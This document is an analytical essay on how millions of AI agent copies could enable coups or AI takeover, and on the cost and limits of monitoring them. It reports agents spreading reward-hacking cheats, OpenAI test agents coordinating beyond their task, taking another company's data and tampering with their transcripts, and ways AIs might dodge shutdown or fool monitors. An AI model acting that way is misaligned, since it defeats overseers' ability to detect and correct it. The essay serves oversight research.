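A leader who seizes power normally needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and they can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state or company boss could replace staff with AIs that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone at an AI company could build AIs that seem to serve the public but follow hidden orders. Those AIs could pass the loyalty on to the next generation.
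- **Exclusive access:** a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies at human speed, assuming each needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Because the copies work around the clock, they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The world's research and development workforce is about 20 million full-time equivalents. About 4.6 million copies running all year would match their hours, and OpenAI may already have enough chips to run half that many.

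A plotter who replaces people with AIs leaves fewer people who could refuse to help or warn others. The number of AIs needed depends on whose cooperation they replace. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, perhaps a few thousand soldiers, when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. Replacing a whole army and civil service would take millions of AI workers, many of which would need robot bodies.

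The danger of an AI-enabled coup overlaps with the danger of a takeover by the AIs themselves. One reply to *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, argues that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AIs to seize power for them and would have few people left to keep the AIs in check. If the AIs had their own aims, they could keep that power for themselves.

### Whether copies would act together

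A hundred million AI workers are much less dangerous if each one has its own concerns. Karnofsky mostly assumes they would coordinate and notes that they could simply email one another.

Copies of one model are likely to behave alike because they have the same weights, so a flaw from training is in all of them. Two copies in the same situation will tend to make the same choice even if they never communicate. Human conspirators have to find allies and risk approaching an informer, whereas a copy has some reason to expect the others to agree with it.

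But each copy has its own context and instructions. One may be preparing accounts while another checks them for fraud, and neither has the other's context. If each copy is mainly trying to finish its own task, the one checking the accounts has no reason to protect the one preparing them. The world's AI workers will also come from several developers and have different weights and training.

Whether AI workers turn hostile independently or together matters even when the average risk is the same. Suppose each of 100 million workers has a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile. If the chances are independent, about 100 workers turn hostile, and the rest could help catch them. If the chances all depend on one shared flaw, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 100 million turn hostile together. Monitoring may cope with scattered failures but be useless against a shared one, especially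 if copies of the same model do the monitoring.

#### Cheating among agents

The best experimental evidence comes from 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

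When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. The agents may have considered the cheat a useful method even when they could see that it had been rejected.

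Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest work. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Several results are more reassuring. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks reached 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

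Separate contexts also seemed to limit the spread of cheating. When a conversation moved on to a new problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, slightly above the 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

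Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. A bad habit that would spread among copies of one model might not spread through a mix of several models.

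In these experiments, agents picked up a shortcut that helped with their own tasks. They had no common goal, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A model would have to go against much more of its training to join a plan to overpower people. But the results undermine the hope that a model that behaves well alone will behave well among millions of others.

#### The incident at OpenAI

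A real incident in 2026 came closer to deliberate cooperation. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated anyway, went beyond their task and obtained private information from another company, Hugging Face.

This shows that agents meant to be isolated may not be isolated in practice. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because agents that all want to pass similar tests can have a reason to cooperate without any wider ambition. But it does mean that about a thousand agents can be enough for unplanned coordination to cause trouble outside the company.

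### What might hold a large population back

#### Bodies, money and access

AI workers have no bodies, and the law doesn't let them own property, but Karnofsky argues that they could still be a threat. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about those people, because they could pay or threaten people on Earth, make money in financial markets and operate machines remotely.

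The comparison overstates the AIs' independence. The people on the other planet have their own food, homes and government, while AI workers run on chips owned by someone else, who also collects their wages. Large groups of skilled people without property or authority often have little power.

At $50 an hour, though, AIs doing the work of 300 million full-time workers would earn $30 trillion a year, more than half of the roughly $50 trillion that Forethought estimates the world spends on human labour. So much new labour would push wages down, perhaps a long way. But if the AIs diverted even a small share of their earnings, they could buy a lot of chips and human help.

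An AI could probably get access more easily than money, because employers will give AI workers the access their jobs require. For example, an AI that manages a company's payments needs permission to make them. As AI workers take on more jobs, lack of access becomes a weaker protection against a takeover.

#### Work that doesn't split up

As with AI researchers, a thousand times as many workers rarely produce a thousand times as much. If output grew with the square root of the number of workers, going from a million workers to a billion would increase output only about 32-fold.

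In a takeover, a large AI population would have its biggest advantage in tasks that need many separate conversations or searches, and a smaller one in scientific breakthroughs. Designing a new weapon probably involves a long chain of experiments, and extra workers can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. But the copies could split up the work of persuading a million people almost perfectly, because each conversation is separate.

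#### Switching them off

Data centres are large and need a lot of power, so people know where most of them are. If a group of governments cut power to the 86 sites on Epoch AI's list, they could stop nearly half of the world's AI workers within minutes.

Karnofsky thinks a hostile population could avoid this. The AIs might make a company's servers look as if they were doing ordinary work, or have human allies buy property and run servers there. Once they had one safe site, they could make weapons or gather enough allies that governments would hesitate to attack it. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly when they see a chance to win.

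A large population of AIs would be easy to find, but the disruption from shutting it down may protect it better than any disguise. If AIs did a third of the world's knowledge work, shutting them all down would be like a general strike that included banks, hospitals and power companies, so leaders would want to be very sure of the danger first. A small population would be easier to hide, but shutting it down would cause little disruption. Governments could reduce the disruption from a large shutdown by making sure that essential services can run without AI for a few weeks.

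#### Running the grid and the chip factories

AIs that killed everyone would have to keep their own hardware working. Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person had died. Such a population would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings. More efficient software could let it run more copies for a while, but further growth would require more hardware.

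This would probably be hard, because today's supply chains have problems even with people running them. Gas turbines are regularly out of service, new memory factories take years to open, and helium supplies can fail.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

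Much of their disagreement is about robots. Companies make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That fits Cotra's view that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. She thinks today's robots aren't very useful mainly because their software is weak, so better AI could make existing bodies far more capable.

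Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. He says robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human ones, and that a robot that breaks down every week isn't worth its cost. He once expected small delivery robots, which seemed to work well, to be everywhere soon, but six years later they still weren't. That seems a fair reason to be wary of forecasts based on prototypes. But the company that made them had to earn a profit, while AIs fighting for survival might accept much higher repair costs.

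The other dispute is about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could relearn the rest by trial and error.

Both think AIs would still need people after they stopped needing people's expertise. They discuss a world in which AIs make the decisions and use earpieces to tell human workers what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He guesses it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole.

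An AI that depends on people can still rule them, so this dependence protects against extinction much better than against a takeover. Cotra notes that AIs could manipulate or force people into building the infrastructure they lack. More AI workers wouldn't by themselves end this dependence, because even a billion of them in data centres can't physically replace a failed transformer, but they could help end it sooner by speeding up robotics research.

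### From a million workers to a billion

The table gives rough guesses, based on the comparisons above, of how many AI workers each kind of takeover needs.

| Kind of takeover | AI workers needed | Effect of going from a million to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| From inside one developer | A handful to a few thousand | Small |
| By escaped copies | A few to survive, millions to rival a large state | More chances to escape |
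| Through the economy | About 100 million or more | Very large |
| By a few people using AI | Thousands to several million | Fewer human helpers needed |
| Killing everyone and carrying on | Unknown, plus millions of robots | Small until robots can do the physical work |

The number of copies matters most for a takeover through the economy. A million AI workers would work as many hours as about 4.4 million full-time employees. That is less than half a percent of the world's knowledge workers, and people could switch the AIs off with little disruption. A billion would work more than four times as many hours as all the world's knowledge workers, and people would depend on them for nearly everything done on a computer.

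The more copies are running, the more likely it is that at least one escapes. If each copy had a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping on any given day, a million copies would produce about one escape every three years, and a billion would produce one a day. Whether an escaped copy survives depends on other things, such as how easily it can rent chips and how quickly people notice it.

AIs attempting a takeover from inside an AI developer would need far fewer than a million copies. Their success would depend on which systems they could reach and whether anyone would notice them misusing that access. Someone plotting a takeover with a million loyal AI workers could replace the staff of most institutions. Having a thousand times as many would mainly help with running a whole country afterwards.

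A billion AI workers at 100 watts each would need 100 gigawatts, twice the power capacity of all today's AI sites. For tasks that models can do now, the number of AI workers may be growing five- to eightfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from the middle estimate of 57 to 85 million to a billion in under two years. For the hardest work that models can do in any given year, the number may only be doubling annually, and the same increase would take about four years.

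## How many agents each human overseer would face, and what monitoring costs

If everyone at the frontier AI developers did nothing but supervise, each person would oversee about 700 AI workers. That is the 7 million workers OpenAI's chips could run, divided by Epoch AI's rough count of 10,000 staff across all the frontier developers. People could read only a tiny fraction of what so many workers write. Other AI systems could read all of it, probably for 5% to 10% of the cost of the work, but people would still have to deal with the alerts those systems raise.

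### The oversight ratio

The oversight ratio of 700 AI workers per human overseer is probably too low for OpenAI, because it compares one company's AI workers with several companies' staff, most of whom have other jobs. Only about 2.3 million of the 7 million AI workers would be running at any moment, or 230 for each person on shift. But staff would still have to check the overnight work in the morning, so 700 is the better figure for a day's output.

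A human manager usually supervises five to fifteen people. With ten, a manager who did nothing else could spend 48 minutes a day on each. With 700, the time falls to 41 seconds, enough to read about 160 words.

Large organisations get around this limit with layers of managers. If every manager had ten subordinates, 7 million workers would need 700,000 direct managers and 70,000 managers above them. The total across all seven layers would be nearly 780,000. The 10,000 staff could fill the top five layers, but AIs would have to fill the bottom two, so no person would directly supervise any of the workers.

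Something like this is already happening on a small scale. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and judge the results.

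The number of workers a person can supervise also depends on how long checking a task takes compared with doing it. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Someone who needs half an hour to check each 16-hour task can keep up with 32 workers running at human speed. To keep up with 700, they would have to check each task in 82 seconds.

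The ratio looks much easier to manage across the whole economy. The middle estimate for the world's inference chips was 250 to 370 million full-time equivalents, and there are about a billion human knowledge workers, so there would be one AI worker for every three or four of them. An accountant who shares an AI assistant with two colleagues can probably check its work. The ratio becomes extreme when a few organisations run most of the AI workers, as the AI developers do for their own research.

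Customers already do a lot of checking for OpenAI by reading its chatbot's replies. But each customer sees only their own conversations and mainly wants to know whether the answer is useful. A problem that shows up once in a million conversations would look like a one-off mistake to the person who saw it.

### How much a person can read

At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 114,000 words in eight hours, or 152,000 tokens. OpenAI's models produce around 19 trillion tokens a day, so reading one day's output would take about 125 million people. A team of 1,000 reviewers would read 0.0008% of it. The actual share would be even smaller, because 238 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and checking code or accounts is much slower.

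Reading the output often isn't enough to judge it, either. To check whether an agent summarised a contract correctly, for example, a reviewer has to look at the contract. The office agents described earlier each write about 50,000 tokens in a workday, so one person could read the output of three. But each agent also takes in about 1.5 million tokens of new material a day, such as spreadsheets and company filings, which would take a person ten days to read.

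Reviewers could read summaries instead. If each AI worker's day were summarized in 100 words, about 6,100 people could read all 7 million summaries, which is no more than the frontier developers' total staff. But an AI would have to write the summaries, and it would leave out any mistakes it hadn't noticed and anything it wanted to hide. *AI agents and painted facades*, an essay on LessWrong, warns against relying on "the proxies our agents fool us with". It proposes better interfaces that pick out the most important parts of an agent's records, so that people can look at the evidence itself.

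### What random sampling catches

Companies often check work by sampling it, and a small sample can be enough to find a common problem. Suppose each of the 7 million AI workers produces ten transcripts a day, each the full record of one task. That makes 70 million transcripts a day, averaging about 270,000 tokens each. Reading one takes a reviewer nearly two days, so 1,000 reviewers can finish about 560 a day.

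If reviewers read a random share *c* of all transcripts, and some kind of misconduct happens *k* times, the chance that they see at least one case is:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Times the misconduct happens | 0.0008% read (1,000 reviewers) | 1% read | 10% read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
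| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On average, misconduct happens 1/*c* times before reviewers first see it. With 1,000 reviewers, that is 125,000 times. The agents reach that number in under two days if one transcript in a thousand contains the misconduct, and in nearly five years if one in a million does.

Sampling is therefore a good way to find bad habits, such as agents claiming to have run tests when they haven't. Copies of one model tend to have the same habits, so a developer can learn from one bad transcript what thousands of other copies are doing. But random sampling is close to useless against a single act of theft or sabotage. These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise all the misconduct they read. If they miss half of it, effective coverage is halved.

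Reviewers can cover more of the risky work by choosing which transcripts to read. If one in a thousand involves moving money or changing security settings, reviewers could concentrate on those 70,000 a day. The same 1,000 people would then cover 0.8% of the riskiest work, a thousand times the earlier share, but reading all 70,000 would still take 125,000 people.

Finding a rare problem can require a lot of reading, as in Anthropic's recent search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet without permission during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. There were four incidents in total, and one from January didn't come to light until August. Reading the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken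 one person about 770 years of full-time work. Anthropic used its own models to examine them.

### What reviewers do when the load grows

The best evidence on how people cope with extra reviewing comes from software companies. Programmers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before the change goes into the product. AI has made these changes much faster to write.

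*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. The developers reached the target after ten months.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer each month | 21 | 44 |
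| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review. They coped mostly by approving changes without comment. The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

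So the amount of careful reviewing seems to have grown with the number of reviewers and hardly at all with the amount of code. If that holds at higher loads, a tenfold increase in changes per reviewer would cut the share of changes that get a written comment from 39% to about 4%. This extrapolates from one company, and some simple changes need no comment even when reviewed carefully.

With lighter human review, the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and the number of follow-up fixes didn't rise unusually. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they point out that these measures miss many defects and any problem that takes years to show up, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The results could also mean that the AI reviewers were doing a good job, or that much of the earlier human review hadn't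 been catching much.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in code from 224 organisations that publish AI software openly. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agents, so AI explains only part of the difference between them and other contributors.

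Most respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they had more code changes to review since AI-written ones became common, and many complained of low-effort submissions from newcomers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports, from interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The developers did find AI tools useful for explaining changes and deciding which ones deserved attention. At least one company, StrongDM, has stopped trying to keep up and instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

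#### Supervision inside Anthropic

AI developers are also handing over more of their own research to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, September 2026) covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well people can oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It is the source of the earlier figures for the share of work that AI did with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

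IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records such as chat messages and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's involvement from none to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

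These measurements are weak because a model grades how independently models from its own family work, and Anthropic calls the metrics a prototype. But the rise is too large for grading error alone to explain, unless the grading method changed. In the quarter of the work that AI now leads, people mostly see the instructions and the result, and few of the steps in between.

HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some people already see human review as a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic.

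### What automated monitoring costs

A monitor is a model that reads what AI workers do and flags anything suspicious. The monitoring budget is what a company spends on checking as a share of what it spends on the work. For the automated part, it is:

cost share = tokens the monitor reads × monitor's cost per token ÷ cost of the work

Suppose the monitor is a tenth the size of the worker and uses a tenth as much energy per token. If it reads everything once, it uses at most about 10% as much energy as the worker, because the worker already read or wrote every token. It will usually use less, since reading a token takes less energy than writing one and the worker rereads its own history many times.

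The office workday from earlier gives a more exact figure. Its tokens cost $15.50 at Opus 4.7's list prices. The monitor needs to read the 1.55 million uncached tokens once, which costs about 78 cents at a tenth of the price for fresh input, or 5% of the day's token cost.

To stop a harmful action, the monitor has to check each step before it happens rather than read the transcript afterwards. It must therefore refer back to the history each time, as the worker does. Caching keeps the overhead to about 9%.

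With a fixed power supply, monitoring leaves less electricity for working agents. If monitoring uses *m* times as much power as the work, the number of working agents falls to 1/(1 + *m*) of what it would be without monitoring. The table assumes that the monitor's share of the cost matches its share of the power.

| Monitor | What it reads | Cost share | Workers left from 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
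| A tenth of the worker's price | Only what the worker writes | 0.2% | 6.99 million |
| A tenth of the worker's price | Everything, once | 5% | 6.7 million |
| A tenth of the worker's price | Everything, before each step | 9% | 6.4 million |
| Same price as the worker | Everything, once | 50% | 4.7 million |
| Same price as the worker | Everything, before each step | 94% | 3.6 million |

These figures exclude the text the monitor writes. A short verdict would add almost nothing, but if the monitor wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each of 130 steps, the lighter version of monitoring would use another 2%.

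The size of the monitor matters far more than how often it reads. A small model may be able to detect an agent deleting a database, but it could miss a subtle flaw that a much stronger model puts into a security system. If monitors have to be as capable as the workers, monitoring everything would cut the AI population by a third to a half. Companies under pressure to get more work from their chips would probably be reluctant to accept that loss.

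Published overheads are mostly near the low end. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen chatbot conversations for help with making weapons, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A successor in 2026 cut this to about 1%. It uses very little compute to check every conversation, relying on numbers the model has already calculated, and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. But this system looks for a few kinds of dangerous content, which is easier than judging whether an agent's work is honest.

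*Announcing Watcher Live*, from the AI safety company Apollo Research, describes a commercial monitor that blocks coding agents' dangerous actions before they happen. Apollo says the monitor adds 3% to 5% to the cost of the agents, or 1% to 3% in a cheaper version. It also says the monitor catches 93% of severe failures and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Apollo sells the monitor, so it has reasons to choose flattering tests, but the costs are plausible because they fall between the table's estimates for small monitors.

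Monitoring costs could rise as AI agents improve. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* quotes Google's view that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". It also mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### How much agent work developers check

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on its own monitoring. One of the two parts of that monitoring is a system that checks agents' actions before they happen. According to IT之家, it handled over a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or around 21,000.

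The other system reads transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, and people then look at the 50 or so with the highest priority. At ten minutes each, those 50 would take one person about a day. Reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full time.

Anthropic also says that its monitoring flags 0.1% to 0.2% of agent activity. If that share applies to transcripts, the system scans 50 to 100 million a week, and people read one in every one to two million. Whether a person sees the worst transcript then depends on how well the monitor ranks them. Reading 50 may be plenty if the worst one is reliably near the top of the list, but no person will read it if it is ranked 3,000th.

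The company hasn't said how much of its computing power it uses for monitoring. It reported that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development went to safety research. That figure excludes the computing for safety classifiers, so it doesn't measure the total used for monitoring.

A low error rate doesn't help with work that the monitor never checks. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifier for catching biological risks never ran on the system the company used to collect feedback from contractors, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026). About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations through that system. Someone had used a setting meant for internal tests, which turned off both the blocking and the log that would have shown the blocking was off. Anthropic later scanned the saved conversations with another model, had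 people check 62 of the most worrying ones, and found no misuse that would have given real help to an attacker.

The share of misconduct a company catches is roughly the share of work it monitors multiplied by the share of misconduct the monitor detects in that work. A monitor that detects 93% of misconduct in the work it checks, but checks only half the work, catches less than half of all misconduct. Monitoring more of the work may only require checking that the software is switched on, so it's probably a better use of effort than improving the monitor from 93% to 95%.

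### The cost of false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces many false alarms when it checks millions of transcripts. With 7 million workers, ten transcripts each a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would produce 70,000 false alerts every day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 11,700 hours, the full working day of about 1,460 people. Covering weekends and holidays would take around 2,100 employees, a fifth of the frontier developers' total staff.

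In ten minutes, a reviewer can read about 3,200 tokens, or roughly 1% of an average transcript, and so has to rely on the monitor to identify the right passage.

Almost all the alerts would be false. If one transcript in a million contained serious misconduct, there would be 70 cases a day, and a monitor that caught 93% of them would flag 65. Those 65 would be mixed in with about 70,000 alerts, or one in 1,080. A reviewer who checked 48 alerts a day would see a real case about once a month. Code reviewers find real mistakes far more often than that, yet they still tire and start approving changes without comment.

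A second monitor that checks the first one's alerts can greatly reduce the number people have to review. If it dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, reviewers get about 760 alerts a day, of which nearly 60 are real. Sixteen people could review them, and each would see several real cases a day. The second monitor only has to read 0.1% of the transcripts, so it can be a large model. Even if it cost ten times as much per token as the worker, it would add only about 0.5% to the cost of the work. But more misconduct gets through, because the second monitor dismisses 6 or 7 of the 70 real cases in addition to the 5 that the first one misses.

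False alarms are a bigger problem when the monitor checks single actions. At 130 actions a day each, 7 million workers take 910 million actions a day. A false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper end of what Apollo reports, would stop about 9 million harmless actions a day. People could review only a small part of those, so the agents would have to try something else or a second monitor would have to decide. Anthropic's rate of one block per 47,000 actions, which includes correct blocks, would produce only about 19,000 blocks a day. Anthropic's monitor may let more harmful actions through, so the lower rate doesn't show that it is more accurate.

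### When monitors share the workers' faults

A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of misconduct and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same cases, 10% still gets past both, and the second monitor adds to the cost without catching anything more.

The problem is worse when the monitor is a copy of the worker, since they share any flaw from training. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic searched, the operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. A monitor with the same instructions and habits might well have agreed. But Anthropic's models later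 helped work out what had happened, so a monitor that shares the worker's origin can still be useful, at least when someone tells it what to look for.

Monitors also depend on accurate records. Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent models have become harder to oversee. They also worry that people will lose the skills to notice when something is wrong as AI does more of the research.

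A company can estimate how often a monitor misses misconduct by planting transcripts that contain known misconduct and counting the misses. If it plants 300 and the monitor catches them all, the true miss rate for that kind of misconduct is probably below 1%. That result may not hold for misconduct that differs from the planted examples, including kinds nobody has thought of. Using a monitor from another developer should also help, because it was trained differently. But developers train on much of the same text, so their models could still share some faults.

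One reply is that AI overseers can be copied as easily as AI workers. *AI agents and painted facades* argues that human review can't scale to millions of agents, so agents will have to audit other agents. This is right about the compute required, because a monitor that uses 10% as much compute as the work it checks will use the same share whether there are a thousand workers or a billion.

Monitors could also make the oversight ratio look much better. If monitoring used 10% as much compute as the work itself, the chips would run about 6.4 million workers and the equivalent of 640,000 more as monitors. If the 10,000 staff supervised only the monitors, the ratio would be 64 to 1. A second layer of monitors, using 10% as much compute as the first, would bring it down to about 6 to 1, a normal ratio for a human manager. The two layers would use only 11% as much compute as the workers.

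The weakness is that each layer passes on only the misconduct it notices. If two layers each catch 90% of what reaches them, people hear about 81% of the misconduct, which seems acceptable. But if the layers share a fault, people might hear about none of it, even though the ratio would still be a reassuring 6 to 1.

Adding chips doesn't add human reviewers, either. At the same false-alarm rate, a billion AI workers would trigger 10 million false alerts a day, which would take over 200,000 people to handle. To keep the number of reviewers at the original 1,460, a developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.0007%. If the AI population grows five- to eightfold a year, the developer would have to make that improvement within about three years.
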